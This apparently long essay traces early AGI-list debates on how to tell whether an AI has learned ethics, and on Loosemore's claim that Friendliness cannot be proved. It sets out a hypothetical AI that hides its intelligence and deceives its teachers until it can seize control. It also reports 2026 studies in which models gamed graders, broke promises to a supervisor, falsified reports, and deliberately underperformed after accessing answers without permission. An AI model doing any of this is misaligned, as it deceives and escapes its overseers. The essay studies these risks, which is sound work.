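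## How to tell whether ethics has been learned

Loosemore expected an AGI's teachers to notice if it was learning the wrong values, and Goertzel hoped to check a young system's progress. But teachers mostly see behaviour, and a pupil can behave well without having learned the intended values. Yudkowsky thought this made raising an ethical machine much more dangerous than it looked. In arguments with Goertzel and Hibbard, he described one pupil that follows its lessons only while it benefits from doing so, and another that follows them sincerely but has misunderstood them.

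### The selfish pupil

In a 2003 exchange on the AGI list, Goertzel said he did not know whether anyone needed a systematic theory of AGI morality, and expected to find out by experimenting with AGI systems. Yudkowsky replied that Goertzel was relying on experience to learn whether experience was enough, and he argued that some mistakes show no warning signs until it is too late.

His example was a programmer who believes that morality is rational self-interest and that an AGI's intelligence can grow only steadily. The programmer builds a completely selfish AI. While it is young, he controls most of what it knows. He tells it that cooperation serves its interests and punishes it when it fails to cooperate. The AI learns to cooperate for selfish reasons, as his theory predicts, so he sees nothing wrong.

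Eventually the AI becomes intelligent enough to see that he has made two factual mistakes. A superintelligence would gain more by turning humans into computing hardware than by trading with them, and its own intelligence is growing much faster than he thinks. It also understands deception, because he had to explain it to teach the AI why cooperators take precautions. It hides how intelligent it has become and gives him an optimistic theory of the wealth humans and AIs will create together. Then it offers to design a much better antibiotic if he lets it experiment with protein synthesis. A year later, the AI has converted the solar system into computing hardware. Yudkowsky thought this would take much less time, and said a year only because Goertzel expected slower growth.

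The programmer's theory resembles Hall's view, a few years later, that self-interest was one of the traits that would keep a machine moral. Goertzel did not plan to build a selfish AI, but Novamente's simplest goal was to increase the satisfaction of its own PleasureNode. It could therefore have come to care about that satisfaction and not about the people its teachers rewarded it for helping.

As a selfish pupil grows stronger, its behaviour may worsen suddenly rather than gradually. Suppose cooperating is worth 10 points to it, while taking over is worth 1,000 points if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, because its teachers will switch it off. The pupil cooperates as long as its chance of success is below 1%. A rise from 0.9% to 1.1% is therefore enough to make it attack, and teachers who looked for a trend in its behaviour beforehand would not find one.

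Its record may even be too good. Suppose a teacher starts out thinking it equally likely that her pupil cares about people or only about itself. A caring pupil makes honest mistakes and passes 95% of her tests. A selfish one studies what she is looking for and passes 99%. If the pupil passes fifty tests in a row, the probability that it cares is

0.95⁵⁰ / (0.95⁵⁰ + 0.99⁵⁰) ≈ 0.11.

She should now be more worried than when she started. But if she can devise tests that the pupil does not recognise as tests, and a selfish pupil passes only half of them, ten passes in a row would raise the probability that the pupil cares from 50% to about 99.8%.

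Goertzel agreed that a silent failure of this kind could happen, but he had read nothing by Yudkowsky that gave even a rough idea of how likely it was. Yudkowsky answered that the outcome depends on patterns in human error, which nobody can formally prove. He added that every mistake about AI morality he had seen could lead to such a failure. His answer shows that the danger is easy to overlook, but it doesn't give the estimate Goertzel wanted.

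The story also skips a likely stage in which the pupil lies badly. Like a young child, the pupil will probably think of deceiving its teachers before it is any good at it, and they may catch its first lies. In a soft takeoff this stage could last for years, but this helps the teachers only if they treat a lie as evidence about the pupil's values. If they just punish each lie they catch, they may teach the pupil to tell only the lies they would miss.

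### Tiny smiling faces

A pupil can also go wrong without deceiving anyone, as Yudkowsky argued in a dispute with Bill Hibbard that began in May 2003. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) complained that the Singularity Institute's guidelines left programmers to interpret words such as "good" and "mistaken". He feared that the wealthy organisations able to build powerful AIs would define these words to suit themselves, and wanted government regulation to stop them.

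Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one enforceable regulation that would help. On 29 May he proposed that any sufficiently powerful learning machine must have human happiness as its only initial source of reward. As in Hibbard's 2001 proposal, an algorithm would recognise happiness from people's faces and voices. Yudkowsky replied the same day that a machine could satisfy this rule by drugging people, or by making "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The rule would seem to work as long as the machine lacked the power to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight.

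Hibbard answered that this described a reflex, not intelligence. An intelligent machine would build a model of the world and learn from it that happiness goes with family life, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. A baby's love for its mother begins with warmth and milk and grows into something much richer. Hibbard said he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

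But Hibbard presumably loved his wife as well as the sound of her voice. If he had cared only about the sound, understanding her better would just have helped him get more of it, and the tape recording might have satisfied him. He needed to show that a machine's values would grow along with its understanding.

The dispute resumed in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that used Hibbard's 2001 proposal as an example of technical failure. Molecular pictures of smiley faces, which might fill the galaxy, replaced the mannequins of the earlier example. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by assuming that an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy could not tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. Even a simple neural network, Hibbard argued, could learn to tell them apart.

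Hibbard also thought better training would remove the problem. In 2004 he had replaced the fixed recognition of happiness with two learning processes. One learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and is rewarded when the people it currently recognises agree with it. The other learns how to act and is rewarded when those people are happy. He asked Yudkowsky to attack a strong version of this design. For example, it would count a dead person as maximally unhappy, so that the AI would have no reason to kill unhappy people, and it would model what makes each person happy in the long term.

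Robin Lee Powell, another SL4 member, thought that even this version would switch on people's pleasure centres and leave them on. Hibbard replied that most people would not recognise the result as long-term life satisfaction, so the AI would not either. Powell said that he cared about what people say they want, whereas Hibbard's AI cared only about what makes them happy. Hibbard thought the AI would take account of what people say, because speech is one of the ways they express emotion. That is true before the AI acts, but afterwards, people with their pleasure centres permanently on might say they were delighted.

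### Telling things apart and classifying them

Yudkowsky had two answers to the charge of contradiction. The first, on 6 June, was that a young AI cannot fill a galaxy with smiley faces, so nobody ever corrects it for doing so. By the time it can, he wrote, "your frantic frowns are outweighed by a vast number of tiny molecular smileyfaces".

Six days later Yudkowsky answered more generally that being able to tell two things apart does not determine whether to put them in the same category. He agreed that a superintelligence could easily tell a smiley face from a smiling human. Any two different pictures are different strings of digits, and a computer can compare them.

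He imagined an AI that learns from fifteen labelled examples. Three are human smiles, which its teachers mark as good. The other twelve are dogs, cats, boats and a car, which they mark as bad. Later it sees eighteen new pictures, including two human smiles, three smiley faces, some galaxies and some nanofactories. The rule "human smiles are good" and the rule "anything shaped like a smile is good" both fit all fifteen examples. But the rules give different labels to the three smiley faces, and nothing in the new pictures shows which rule the teachers meant.

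There are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to sort eighteen things into good and bad. The AI's way of learning has to favour one of them, and a more powerful AI that learns the same way from the same examples may favour the same wrong one. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story about a US Army neural network that was meant to detect camouflaged tanks but learned to detect cloudy days. He said a network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake. He admitted in the chapter that the story may be apocryphal.

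Hibbard replied that people broadly agree on how to classify things, which is how they understand one another. He argued that an AI rewarded for agreeing with people would learn this consensus, including that a molecular smiley face is not a human being.

This answers the example with fifteen pictures well, because the AI could ask about the smiley faces and learn the right rule. Language models have since learned such distinctions. But knowing what people mean by happiness does not make a machine pursue it, as Bensinger later argued against Loosemore.

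Hibbard's two learning processes are also circular, because the correction he relied on would work only if the AI could already tell who is human. The AI seeks agreement from whatever it currently recognises as human, so if it is wrong about that, it counts the approval of the wrong things. Yudkowsky imagined molecular speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" If the AI mistook such speakers for people and built a trillion of them, it would have the approval of 99.2% of those it consulted even if all eight billion humans objected.

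### What evidence would reveal each failure

Teachers would need different evidence to detect a selfish pupil and a mistaken one.

| | Selfish pupil | Mistaken pupil |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Its own advantage | Whatever it thinks the lesson was about |
| Why it behaves well at first | Good behaviour pays | Its mistake makes no difference in the cases it meets |
| When it goes wrong | When it no longer needs its teachers | When it meets, or can create, a case the lessons left out |
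| What would reveal it | A change in what it believes will pay, or a test it does not recognise | An unusual case, or a question about one |

An AI that has misunderstood its ethical lessons is easier to catch than a selfish one, because it will answer questions honestly. If it has learned to value smiley faces and someone asks whether a galaxy full of them would be a good thing, it will say yes. The question is easy to ask, but somebody has to think of it. A selfish AI will work out which answer its teacher wants and give that.

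Researchers have found real systems that learned the wrong lesson, and these cases are better documented than the tank story. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. The paper also cites a system for diagnosing pneumonia that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. Moving the coin can expose the first mistake, and testing the system on X-rays from new hospitals can expose the second.

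A mistaken pupil may not stay honest, however. Once it understands that its teachers would correct its idea of happiness, and that the correction would lead to fewer smiley faces, it has a reason to hide the mistake until they can no longer correct it. Yudkowsky's mannequin-making machine of 2003, which waits until it can win, has reached this point. Teachers should therefore ask about strange cases early, before the pupil has a reason to lie.

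Builders could also look inside the AI's mind. Hibbard was suspicious of this, and in a message of 16 May 2003 he criticised the Singularity Institute's guidelines for trying to control an AI's thoughts. He thought builders should concentrate on the AI's values and make sure that its teachers were well-adjusted people who had passed the kind of screening used for those who control major weapons. Screening would keep out teachers who give bad lessons, but it would not reveal whether an AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from good ones.

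### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In 2026 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI found a way to test for something close to the selfish pupil. Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to find out what the grader rewards and do that, which the researchers called reward-seeking. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

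*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes the full experiment, which changed a model's beliefs about the grader to see whether its behaviour changed too. The new belief could have been put in the model's instructions, but capable models suspected a trap. In one case, a model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that.

The researchers instead wrote thousands of fictional documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers, and trained two copies of a model on them. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, and in the second copy's documents these preferences were swapped. If each copy wrote code in the style that the grader preferred in its documents, the model was reward-seeking.

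The documents had to include both the grader and users because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too. In an early trial, the researchers took a model built to please OpenAI's leadership and taught it that EU law required a certain style. The model concluded that the leadership must support EU law, so it adopted the style.

To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership, then tested whether the method could tell them apart. On short programming tasks it always could. On three other sets of tasks it correctly identified the models trained to please the grader and the leadership, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers thought the training had worked least well on this model.

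They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a single reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. This increase was clear on some tasks and small or uncertain on others. The models' preferences among the other parties changed comparatively little.

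In the most revealing test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task. One copy of each version had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. Another copy had learned that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. The researchers ran about 300 trials in each condition and counted how often the model broke its promise.

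| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version in the honesty condition kept its promise 91% of the time, so a teacher who saw only that version might conclude that it had learned to keep its word. The other copy, which had the same original training, broke its promise in almost nine trials out of ten, about as often as the late version did before it read any of the documents. In one transcript, it recalled that the leadership condemned lying, reasoned that the grader would probably run tests on the code, and made the promise while planning to break it. A second experiment, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports, had similar results.

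This is strong evidence that good conduct can depend on what a model thinks its grader wants, but weaker evidence of a selfish pupil like Yudkowsky's. A model may want a high score for its own sake or to protect some other goal, and the experiment does not distinguish the two. There is no sign that o3 was waiting for a chance to take power. The versions tested also lacked the safety training that OpenAI gives the models it releases.

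The late version was also far from a perfect deceiver, since it often wrote down its reasoning. Yudkowsky's story left out this clumsy stage, but developers can't count on it to last. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic used a monitor to examine the internal activity of its model Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, the monitor detected signs that the model was aware of a grader, though neither the task nor the model's writing mentioned one. They also report that a Claude Mythos model accessed a task's correct answers without permission and deliberately handed in a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

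Cheating on a test is easier to see than reward-seeking, and a model can seek reward without cheating. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a model that notices it could cheat on a programming task, decides that the graders would probably catch it, and does the work properly. The model behaves exactly as its developers intended, but it might behave differently if it thought nobody would check.

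### More lessons may produce a better flatterer

More varied teaching is the natural way to correct an AI that has learned the wrong rule, but it may also encourage the AI to concentrate on pleasing its teachers. If the teachers had included a smiley face among their fifteen examples, the AI could have rejected the wrong rule. Bugaj and Goertzel wanted an AGI to see many examples of a principle for similar reasons.

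The simple mathematical model in the post *Physics of RL* helps to explain why. A habit that works in only one kind of task gets reinforcement only from that kind, while reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader will reward, can get it from every kind. According to the post, reward-seeking can therefore come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is varied enough.

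Suppose reward-seeking starts out 10,000 times rarer than the ordinary habit of doing each kind of task properly, and that every success makes any habit that would have produced it 1% more common. Reward-seeking would have produced every success, so over 1,000 successes it becomes about 21,000 times more common. If there is only one kind of task, the ordinary habit grows just as fast and stays 10,000 times more common than reward-seeking. If there are a hundred kinds, each ordinary habit gets only ten successes and grows by about 10%, so reward-seeking ends up almost twice as common as any of them.

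This assumes that doing each task properly is a separate habit. If the pupil had instead learned a general wish to help people, every task would reinforce that wish as well as reward-seeking, so variety would favor neither. Only tasks where pleasing the grader and helping people required different acts could favor one over the other, and on those tasks the grader would, by definition, reward the act that pleased it rather than the one that helped people.

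*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, offers a formal way to test such arguments. It describes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common as measurable quantities. If the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* is right, the cure for the smiley-face problem may make the selfish pupil more likely.

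### Pupils that know they are in school

Yudkowsky's selfish pupil understood that its teachers were shaping it. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found a mild form of this understanding in GLM-5.3, a language model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In ordinary tests with no mention of training, the model occasionally reasoned that training might reinforce whatever it did. It sometimes took into account what kind of agent it wanted to be in future when deciding how to act.

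In the published examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. A teacher might be pleased by a pupil that avoids a bad act because it does not want to become the sort of agent that does such things, but a pupil with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training and so keep those goals. Højmark and Newman guess that this habit of reasoning grew out of reward-seeking during reinforcement learning, since a model that reasons a lot about its grader may also start to reason about how the grader's scores will change it.

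Models have also become better at recognising tests. OpenAI has acknowledged that this has already affected the results of tests that judge a model's values by its behaviour. If a new model takes fewer improper actions than its predecessor in simulated workplace tasks, it may have better values, or it may have recognised more often that it was being tested.

There is reason not to assume the worse explanation. In the o3 study, Højmark and colleagues also tested Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its choice between two coding styles moved only 2 percentage points towards the grader on average, compared with 33 points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. In versions that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward, the shift was 15 points for Kimi and 86 for gpt-oss. So reinforcement learning does not make every model equally responsive to its grader, and training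 that rewards cheating can make models much more responsive.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Olmo's training may have differed from o3's in some way that matters, or the fictional documents may not have changed its beliefs enough to affect its behaviour. If Olmo did absorb them, its indifference to the grader is the kind of evidence that a teacher could never get from good marks alone.

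## Loosemore's argument that Friendliness cannot be proved

If good behaviour is weak evidence of good values, a proof of good values would be useful. Yudkowsky wanted to prove that an AI's goals would survive every change it made to itself. Loosemore thought nobody could produce such a proof for a working AI. His reasons came from research on complex systems, such as economies and brains, in which many interacting parts produce unplanned patterns.

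### The argument step by step

Loosemore set out the argument on SL4 in September 2005 and reissued it in his collected writings the following August. He did not number his steps, but they amount to this:

1. When many simple parts compute, exchange messages and adapt, the whole sometimes shows regular behaviour that no analytic mathematics can derive from the rules the parts follow.
2. A working AGI has to learn its own concepts from the world, and the machinery that does this will consist of parts that interact and adapt.
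3. A working AGI will therefore be a complex system.
4. If nobody can derive a system's overall behaviour from its parts, nobody can absolutely guarantee that behaviour.
5. Friendliness is a matter of overall behaviour, so nobody can absolutely guarantee it.

The claim about adapting parts rests on observation. According to Loosemore, most systems of this kind behave chaotically, and some get stuck in one state soon after they start. A few are orderly, often in ways that are hard to connect with their rules, and similar patterns appear in systems with very different rules.

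Suppose, for example, that a programmer gives a machine the symbol DOG and a list of facts about dogs. The programmer has already done the hard part, connecting the symbol with animals of many shapes and sizes. A machine that makes this connection for itself has to adjust many internal parts as it learns, and each adjustment can affect the others. Loosemore expected a hand-built design to run well on a few concepts supplied by its programmers and then gradually stop working. He compared this to tiling a slightly curved surface with flat tiles, which seem to fit until you have laid a lot of them.

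In his 2007 chapter, *Complex Systems, Artificial Intelligence and Theoretical Psychology*, Loosemore applied the same reasoning to AI research in general. He called the gap between the rules governing the parts and the behaviour of the whole a global-local disconnect.

Loosemore admitted that he had not shown that an AGI must be complex. In a postscript, he wrote that there were "overwhelming indications" that it would be, but that it might turn out otherwise. If an AGI will only probably be complex, his argument shows only that a guarantee is probably impossible. He still defended the argument in a later discussion on LessWrong, citing the 2007 chapter and a 2011 paper.

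The inference from "nobody can derive the behaviour" to "nobody can guarantee it" is also weaker than it looks. Nobody can predict the path of every molecule in a sealed, insulated flask of gas, yet conservation of energy guarantees that their total energy will stay the same. Guaranteeing one property of a system doesn't require predicting everything else about it.

### Epicycles and Bayes' theorem

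Loosemore also accused Yudkowsky and other admirers of Bayes' theorem of mistaking a description of thought for its mechanism. A physicist can use an equation to describe a ball's flight and where a fielder will end up catching it, but the fielder may get there without solving the equation, just by running so that the ball keeps appearing at a steady angle. Similarly, a good thinker's conclusions may agree with Bayes' theorem even if the thinker's brain never calculates probabilities.

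Yudkowsky replied that he used Bayesian inference and expected utility to measure the power of an intelligence, much as an engineer measures the lift of a wing. Knowing how to measure lift is not enough to build an aeroplane, but it helps. He bet that if Loosemore named three subtleties of real intelligence that were missing from the standard theory, he could explain how AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent with infinite computing power, would handle them.

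This sounded to Loosemore like a follower of Ptolemy defending the old astronomy. Ptolemy explained the motion of the planets with epicycles, which are circles whose centres move along other circles. With enough epicycles, an astronomer can reproduce almost any path, so a good fit is poor evidence that planets move that way. An infinitely powerful Bayesian reasoner can likewise account for almost any intelligent behaviour, whatever produces it.

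Yudkowsky answered that astronomers prefer ellipses because ellipses are simpler. If ellipses took too much computation, astronomers might have to approximate them with epicycles, but they should remember that the planets really moved in ellipses. He thought of Bayesian probability as the ellipse and of practical AI methods as approximations that needed less computation.

This is a good defence of Bayes as a standard, but it is less help to someone who wants to prove that a real machine meets the standard, because the machine will have to use the approximations. A complete table of probabilities for 300 yes-or-no facts would have 2³⁰⁰ entries (about 2 × 10⁹⁰), more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A theorem about the ideal reasoner therefore does not show what a machine using approximations will do, and Loosemore expected the complexity to come from the approximations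 and the learning.

Loosemore replied the next day that he was attacking a whole approach and had no list of failures to offer. Quoting an astronomy textbook, he wrote that no observation had at first favoured Copernicus over Ptolemy. Copernicus had to appeal to simplicity, although his model ended up with at least as many circles as Ptolemy's. Loosemore made a similar appeal. A machine with Bayesian parts that was also Bayesian as a whole would behave the same way at both levels, which he said no known complex system did. He called such a machine a "freak" and thought believing in it took blind faith.

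Engineers build machines that behave the same way at both levels. A calculator adds long numbers using parts that add single digits, and nobody considers this strange. Loosemore could reply that a calculator does not adapt to its surroundings. But the calculator's designers chose parts that would combine predictably, whereas researchers had found most of the systems he had in mind in nature or had built them to see what they would do.

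### What Conway's Life can prove

Loosemore's own example was Life, a game without players that the mathematician John Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each of them live or dead. Every cell has eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones, and all the cells change at once according to two rules:

- A live cell stays alive if it has two or three live neighbours. Otherwise it dies.
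- A dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three live neighbours. Otherwise it stays dead.

These rules produce patterns that stay still, patterns that blink, and patterns that travel across the grid. Loosemore thought no equations existed that could derive all the game's regular patterns from its rules.

But anyone can prove something by hand about one of these forms, a travelling pattern of five cells called a glider. In the diagrams below, # marks a live cell and a dot marks a dead one.

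```
Step 0     Step 1     Step 2     Step 3     Step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

In the first step, the top cell and the left-hand cell of the bottom row have only one live neighbour each, so they die. The other three live cells have two or three live neighbours and survive. The dead cells at the left of the second row and below the middle of the bottom row have exactly three live neighbours each, so they come to life. Every other dead cell has too many or too few live neighbours and stays dead. Applying the rules three more times gives the other diagrams.

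At step 4, the glider has its original shape again, one cell further down and one cell further right. The rules are the same everywhere on the grid and at every step, so if the grid is endless and otherwise empty, the glider will keep moving by the same amount every four steps. After 4n steps it will have moved n cells diagonally. Calculating the first four steps is therefore enough to predict its behaviour for ever.

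No calculation can predict the eventual fate of every Life pattern. Gliders and other Life patterns can form a working computer, and Alan Turing proved that no single method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. A method that predicted the fate of every Life pattern would also work on the patterns that run programs, so it could tell whether any program will stop, which Turing proved impossible.

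Turing's theorem concerns all programs at once. It doesn't prevent us from proving that a particular program will stop, such as one that counts down from ten and then halts. Similarly, a limit on what we can prove about Life patterns in general doesn't stop us from proving things about a pattern chosen because it is easy to understand. Loosemore asked for all of the regular forms in Life, "not just some", but a builder of Friendly AI needs a proof about only one machine.

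The theorem is also less relevant to real computers. Powell (2009), in *Alan Turing's results are profound, but not relevant here*, pointed out that the halting problem is unsolvable only for computers with infinite memory. A computer with finite memory has a finite number of states, so if it runs long enough without stopping, it must return to an earlier state and repeat itself. This is little help in practice, because there can be far too many states to check. A Life board of 20 by 20 cells has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible states, about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰. Loosemore's argument could therefore still worry a builder, because a behaviour that is predictable in principle may be impossible for anyone to predict in practice.

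By 2007 Loosemore was asking whether Conway could have written down the patterns he wanted in Life and then worked out the rules that would produce them. Newton could work back from the orbits of the planets to a law of gravity because the two have a compact mathematical relationship. Loosemore thought no such relationship connected Life's patterns with its rules, and Conway settled on his rules after a lot of experimenting. An AI designer who starts with a desired behaviour may be in the same position.

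However, people who build things in Life choose the arrangement of cells and keep the rules fixed. They learn what happens when two gliders collide at a certain angle and use that collision as a component. An AI designer can also choose components whose interactions are already understood, and does not have to deduce from a description of intelligence alone which components would produce it.

### Gliders that hit things

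The glider proof assumes an empty grid. If there is debris in the glider's path, someone has to calculate the collision separately, and changing a single cell is often enough to make a Life pattern dissolve. An AGI that has to learn from the world can't be isolated in this way, so Loosemore's case is stronger for learning machines than for gliders.

Readers of *Agency in Conway's Game of Life* discussed a similar problem, whether a machine built inside Life could clear random debris and then construct a huge smiley face. One thought such a machine might succeed more than 99% of the time, but not always. So a designer who can prove what a pattern does on an empty grid may only be able to estimate its chance of success when the surroundings are unknown.

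In 2008 Loosemore listed four features that he thought would defeat attempts to understand or design a system: its parts remember, adapt, have individual identities, and affect one another in nonlinear ways. Porter, a member of the AGI list, asked the other members for evidence for or against this claim. Elsewhere he objected that the claim, as Loosemore had worded it, would apply to small systems as well as to an enormous AGI.

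The internet provides a counterexample. Many computers that share a connection gradually raise their sending speed until the connection overloads, then halve it. Each computer stores its own speed and adapts it, and the sudden cut makes the system nonlinear. Suppose one computer sends 70 packets a second and another sends 30, a gap of 40. The gap stays the same when both speed up by the same amount, and halves when both halve their speed. After five overloads, the gap is 1.25 packets a second. It keeps shrinking, whatever their starting speeds.

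This simple proof assumes that both computers notice every overload at the same time. Real internet traffic is messier, and engineers also rely on measurement and simulation. But the example has all four of Loosemore's features, and people designed it to produce a particular overall behaviour, so those features don't make proof impossible, though they may make a system harder to understand.

### Wilson's verifiable machine

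Michael Wilson wanted to avoid the problem by designing an AGI that resembled software more than an organism. In October 2005 he argued that such an AGI would also make better use of existing computers, which were designed to run formal software rather than to simulate living things.

Verification of this kind already existed for ordinary programs. Goertzel (2005), in *Formal Verification of Functional Programs*, described it as formally proving that a program has certain properties. His example was Programatica, a set of tools that accepted three sorts of evidence for a claim about a program: the programmer's word, the results of automatic tests, and a formal proof. Suppose the claim is that a program always puts a list of numbers in order. Tests on a thousand random lists may miss a list that the program sorts wrongly, but a proof covers every list.

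Wilson hoped to do something similar for an AGI's goals. In September, he had explained that he would restrict how components could interact, so that any combination of rational components would be rational. The machine could then be complex in some respects and predictable in others, which he said was already true of plenty of existing technology.

He thought such a design was probably possible with unlimited computing power, but did not know whether it could run on a real computer. At first he feared that his restrictions would leave nothing practical to build with. After some research he came to believe that every technique the restrictions ruled out had an acceptable replacement, though he presented this as his opinion. He was working on a demonstration.

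In his September message, Loosemore challenged the Bayesians to show him a working system that formed new and increasingly abstract concepts in areas far from its original programming. In October he asked Wilson when he had last built a complete AGI and tested whether it stayed stable as it learned and dealt with the real world. Wilson admitted that he had not, but objected that nobody else had either, so this could hardly be the standard for taking research seriously.

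Wilson was right about the standard, since Loosemore could not have met it himself. But learning is a serious problem for Wilson's design. As Goertzel had warned in 2002, a goal can stay the same while its meaning shifts. Suppose a theorem shows that a machine will always keep the goal of never harming people. If the machine learns that people in a coma are not people, the theorem will still be true, but those patients will no longer be protected. To prevent this, Wilson would also have had to prove something about the concepts the machine learns.

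A proof might also contain a mistake, or apply to a design that doesn't match the finished machine. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, an essay about the Singularity Institute that Kaj Sotala helped to write, argued that any real AGI would differ from its mathematical ideal and would therefore need the same protections as a machine built without proofs. In the discussion that followed, a research assistant in cryptography recalled a theorem in a major peer-reviewed journal that turned out to be false when a student tried to implement it.

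Yudkowsky replied that he wanted a way to stop small risks from adding up over a billion revisions, not perfect safety. He thought this might be feasible because the early revisions happen inside a computer chip, where events are highly predictable. In that respect, a chip is much closer to the empty grid than the outside world is. But a machine learns its concepts from the outside world, so his answer works better for the goal's code than for its meaning.

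### Loosemore's plan to experiment

Loosemore thought that if nobody could work out a mind's behaviour from its design, researchers should build many designs and observe how they behaved, rather than give up on AGI or on making it safe. In his 2007 chapter, he called this empirical approach "theoretical psychology" and claimed that the few earlier attempts at anything similar had quickly produced impressive results.

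Loosemore wanted software that would let someone who was not an expert programmer build a hundred different cognitive systems each week, feed them all the same data, and compare what happened inside them. He suspected that a working mind might depend on a few odd mechanisms that made no sense at the level of thoughts and concepts. Researchers would have to find these by experiment, because nobody could deduce that they were needed.

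Researchers would study motives the same way. They would give small cognitive systems different motivational systems, of the sort Loosemore hoped would make an AGI safe, and let them interact in simple virtual worlds. They would observe how stable each system was, whether it cooperated with the others and how it responded to threats. They might also track its "thoughts" for early signs of breakdown.

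Wilson thought the experiments on motives were reasonable in themselves but extremely unsafe. He was more doubtful about the search, because people can invent only so much in a week, so a hundred designs would have to be very simple or very similar. He also denied that the method was new. Lenat had tried hundreds of hand-written heuristics in Eurisko, and other researchers had spent at least two decades adjusting the local rules of their systems to see what would happen.

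The size of the search supports Wilson. Ten design choices with two options each give 1,024 possible designs, which Loosemore's laboratory could test in about ten weeks at a hundred designs a week. Twenty choices with ten options each give 10²⁰ designs, which would take about 2 × 10¹⁶ years at the same rate, more than a million times the age of the universe. Loosemore would have needed a good idea of where to look, and Wilson did not see how he planned to get one.

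Experiments on motives can provide useful evidence without a proof. Suppose researchers test 300 systems of the same kind, chosen at random, and none turns violent. If the true rate of violence were 1%, they would have had only about a 5% chance of seeing no violence, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. They can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1% for systems like these, in conditions like the test's.

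But a full AGI would be far larger than the systems researchers had tested, and Loosemore's own argument is a reason not to trust small systems as a guide to large ones. If nobody can derive a system's behaviour from its parts, researchers can't be sure how that behaviour will change when there are many more parts. Loosemore could appeal to his observation that very different complex systems often settle into the same patterns. That would give researchers some hope of finding regularities that hold at every size, but they would still have to check whether this was true of motives.

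### Trained networks and the attempt to explain them

The most capable AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, which are closer to what Loosemore expected than to what Wilson wanted to build. Developers write the training procedure but not the network's concepts. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the network does well, and nobody could have worked out from the rules for adjusting them that the network would learn to write software or discuss ethics.

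This success is consistent with Wilson's position. He wrote in 2005 that people could probably build an AGI through emergence, without a verifiable design, given enough "brute force, neuroscience and/or luck". He thought this a very bad idea because the result would probably be hostile to human goals.

Loosemore's predictions about method turned out less well. In 2008 he warned that researchers who tried to extend a design that worked in narrow cases would make no real progress. But language models improved enormously when developers made a fairly simple design larger and trained it on more text. Developers did learn how to do this much as he had recommended, by training many small networks and measuring the results. They found, before anyone could explain it, that a network's errors in predicting text fall quite smoothly as it gets bigger. This gives some support to extrapolating from small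 systems, but it does not show that a system's motives can be extrapolated in the same way.

Many researchers have tried to explain trained networks by examining their internal activity, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the field's unsolved problems. Its contributors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities. One of them was Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. His profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes monitoring a model's neural activity for signs of deception or awareness of being tested.

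In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey reported that fully explaining trained networks had proved difficult.

This fits Loosemore's argument but does not confirm his claim of impossibility. A network may resist explanation because its behaviour has no compact relationship with its parts, or because it contains a great deal that nobody has yet had time to describe. *Complexity (and/or "Complex Systems")* (1997), a researcher's notebook entry revised as recently as 2025, defines a complex system as one with many strongly interacting components and no simple summary, so that understanding it takes a lot of information. Trained networks are plainly complex by this definition, which allows for the second explanation. People can gather a lot of information, especially with the help of AI, but no amount of help would produce a derivation that doesn't exist.

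In 2005 Loosemore allowed that there might be "other indications of Friendliness" besides a guarantee. A monitor that reads a model's internal activity is one example. It can alert developers to a lie or a dangerous plan, but it might miss others.

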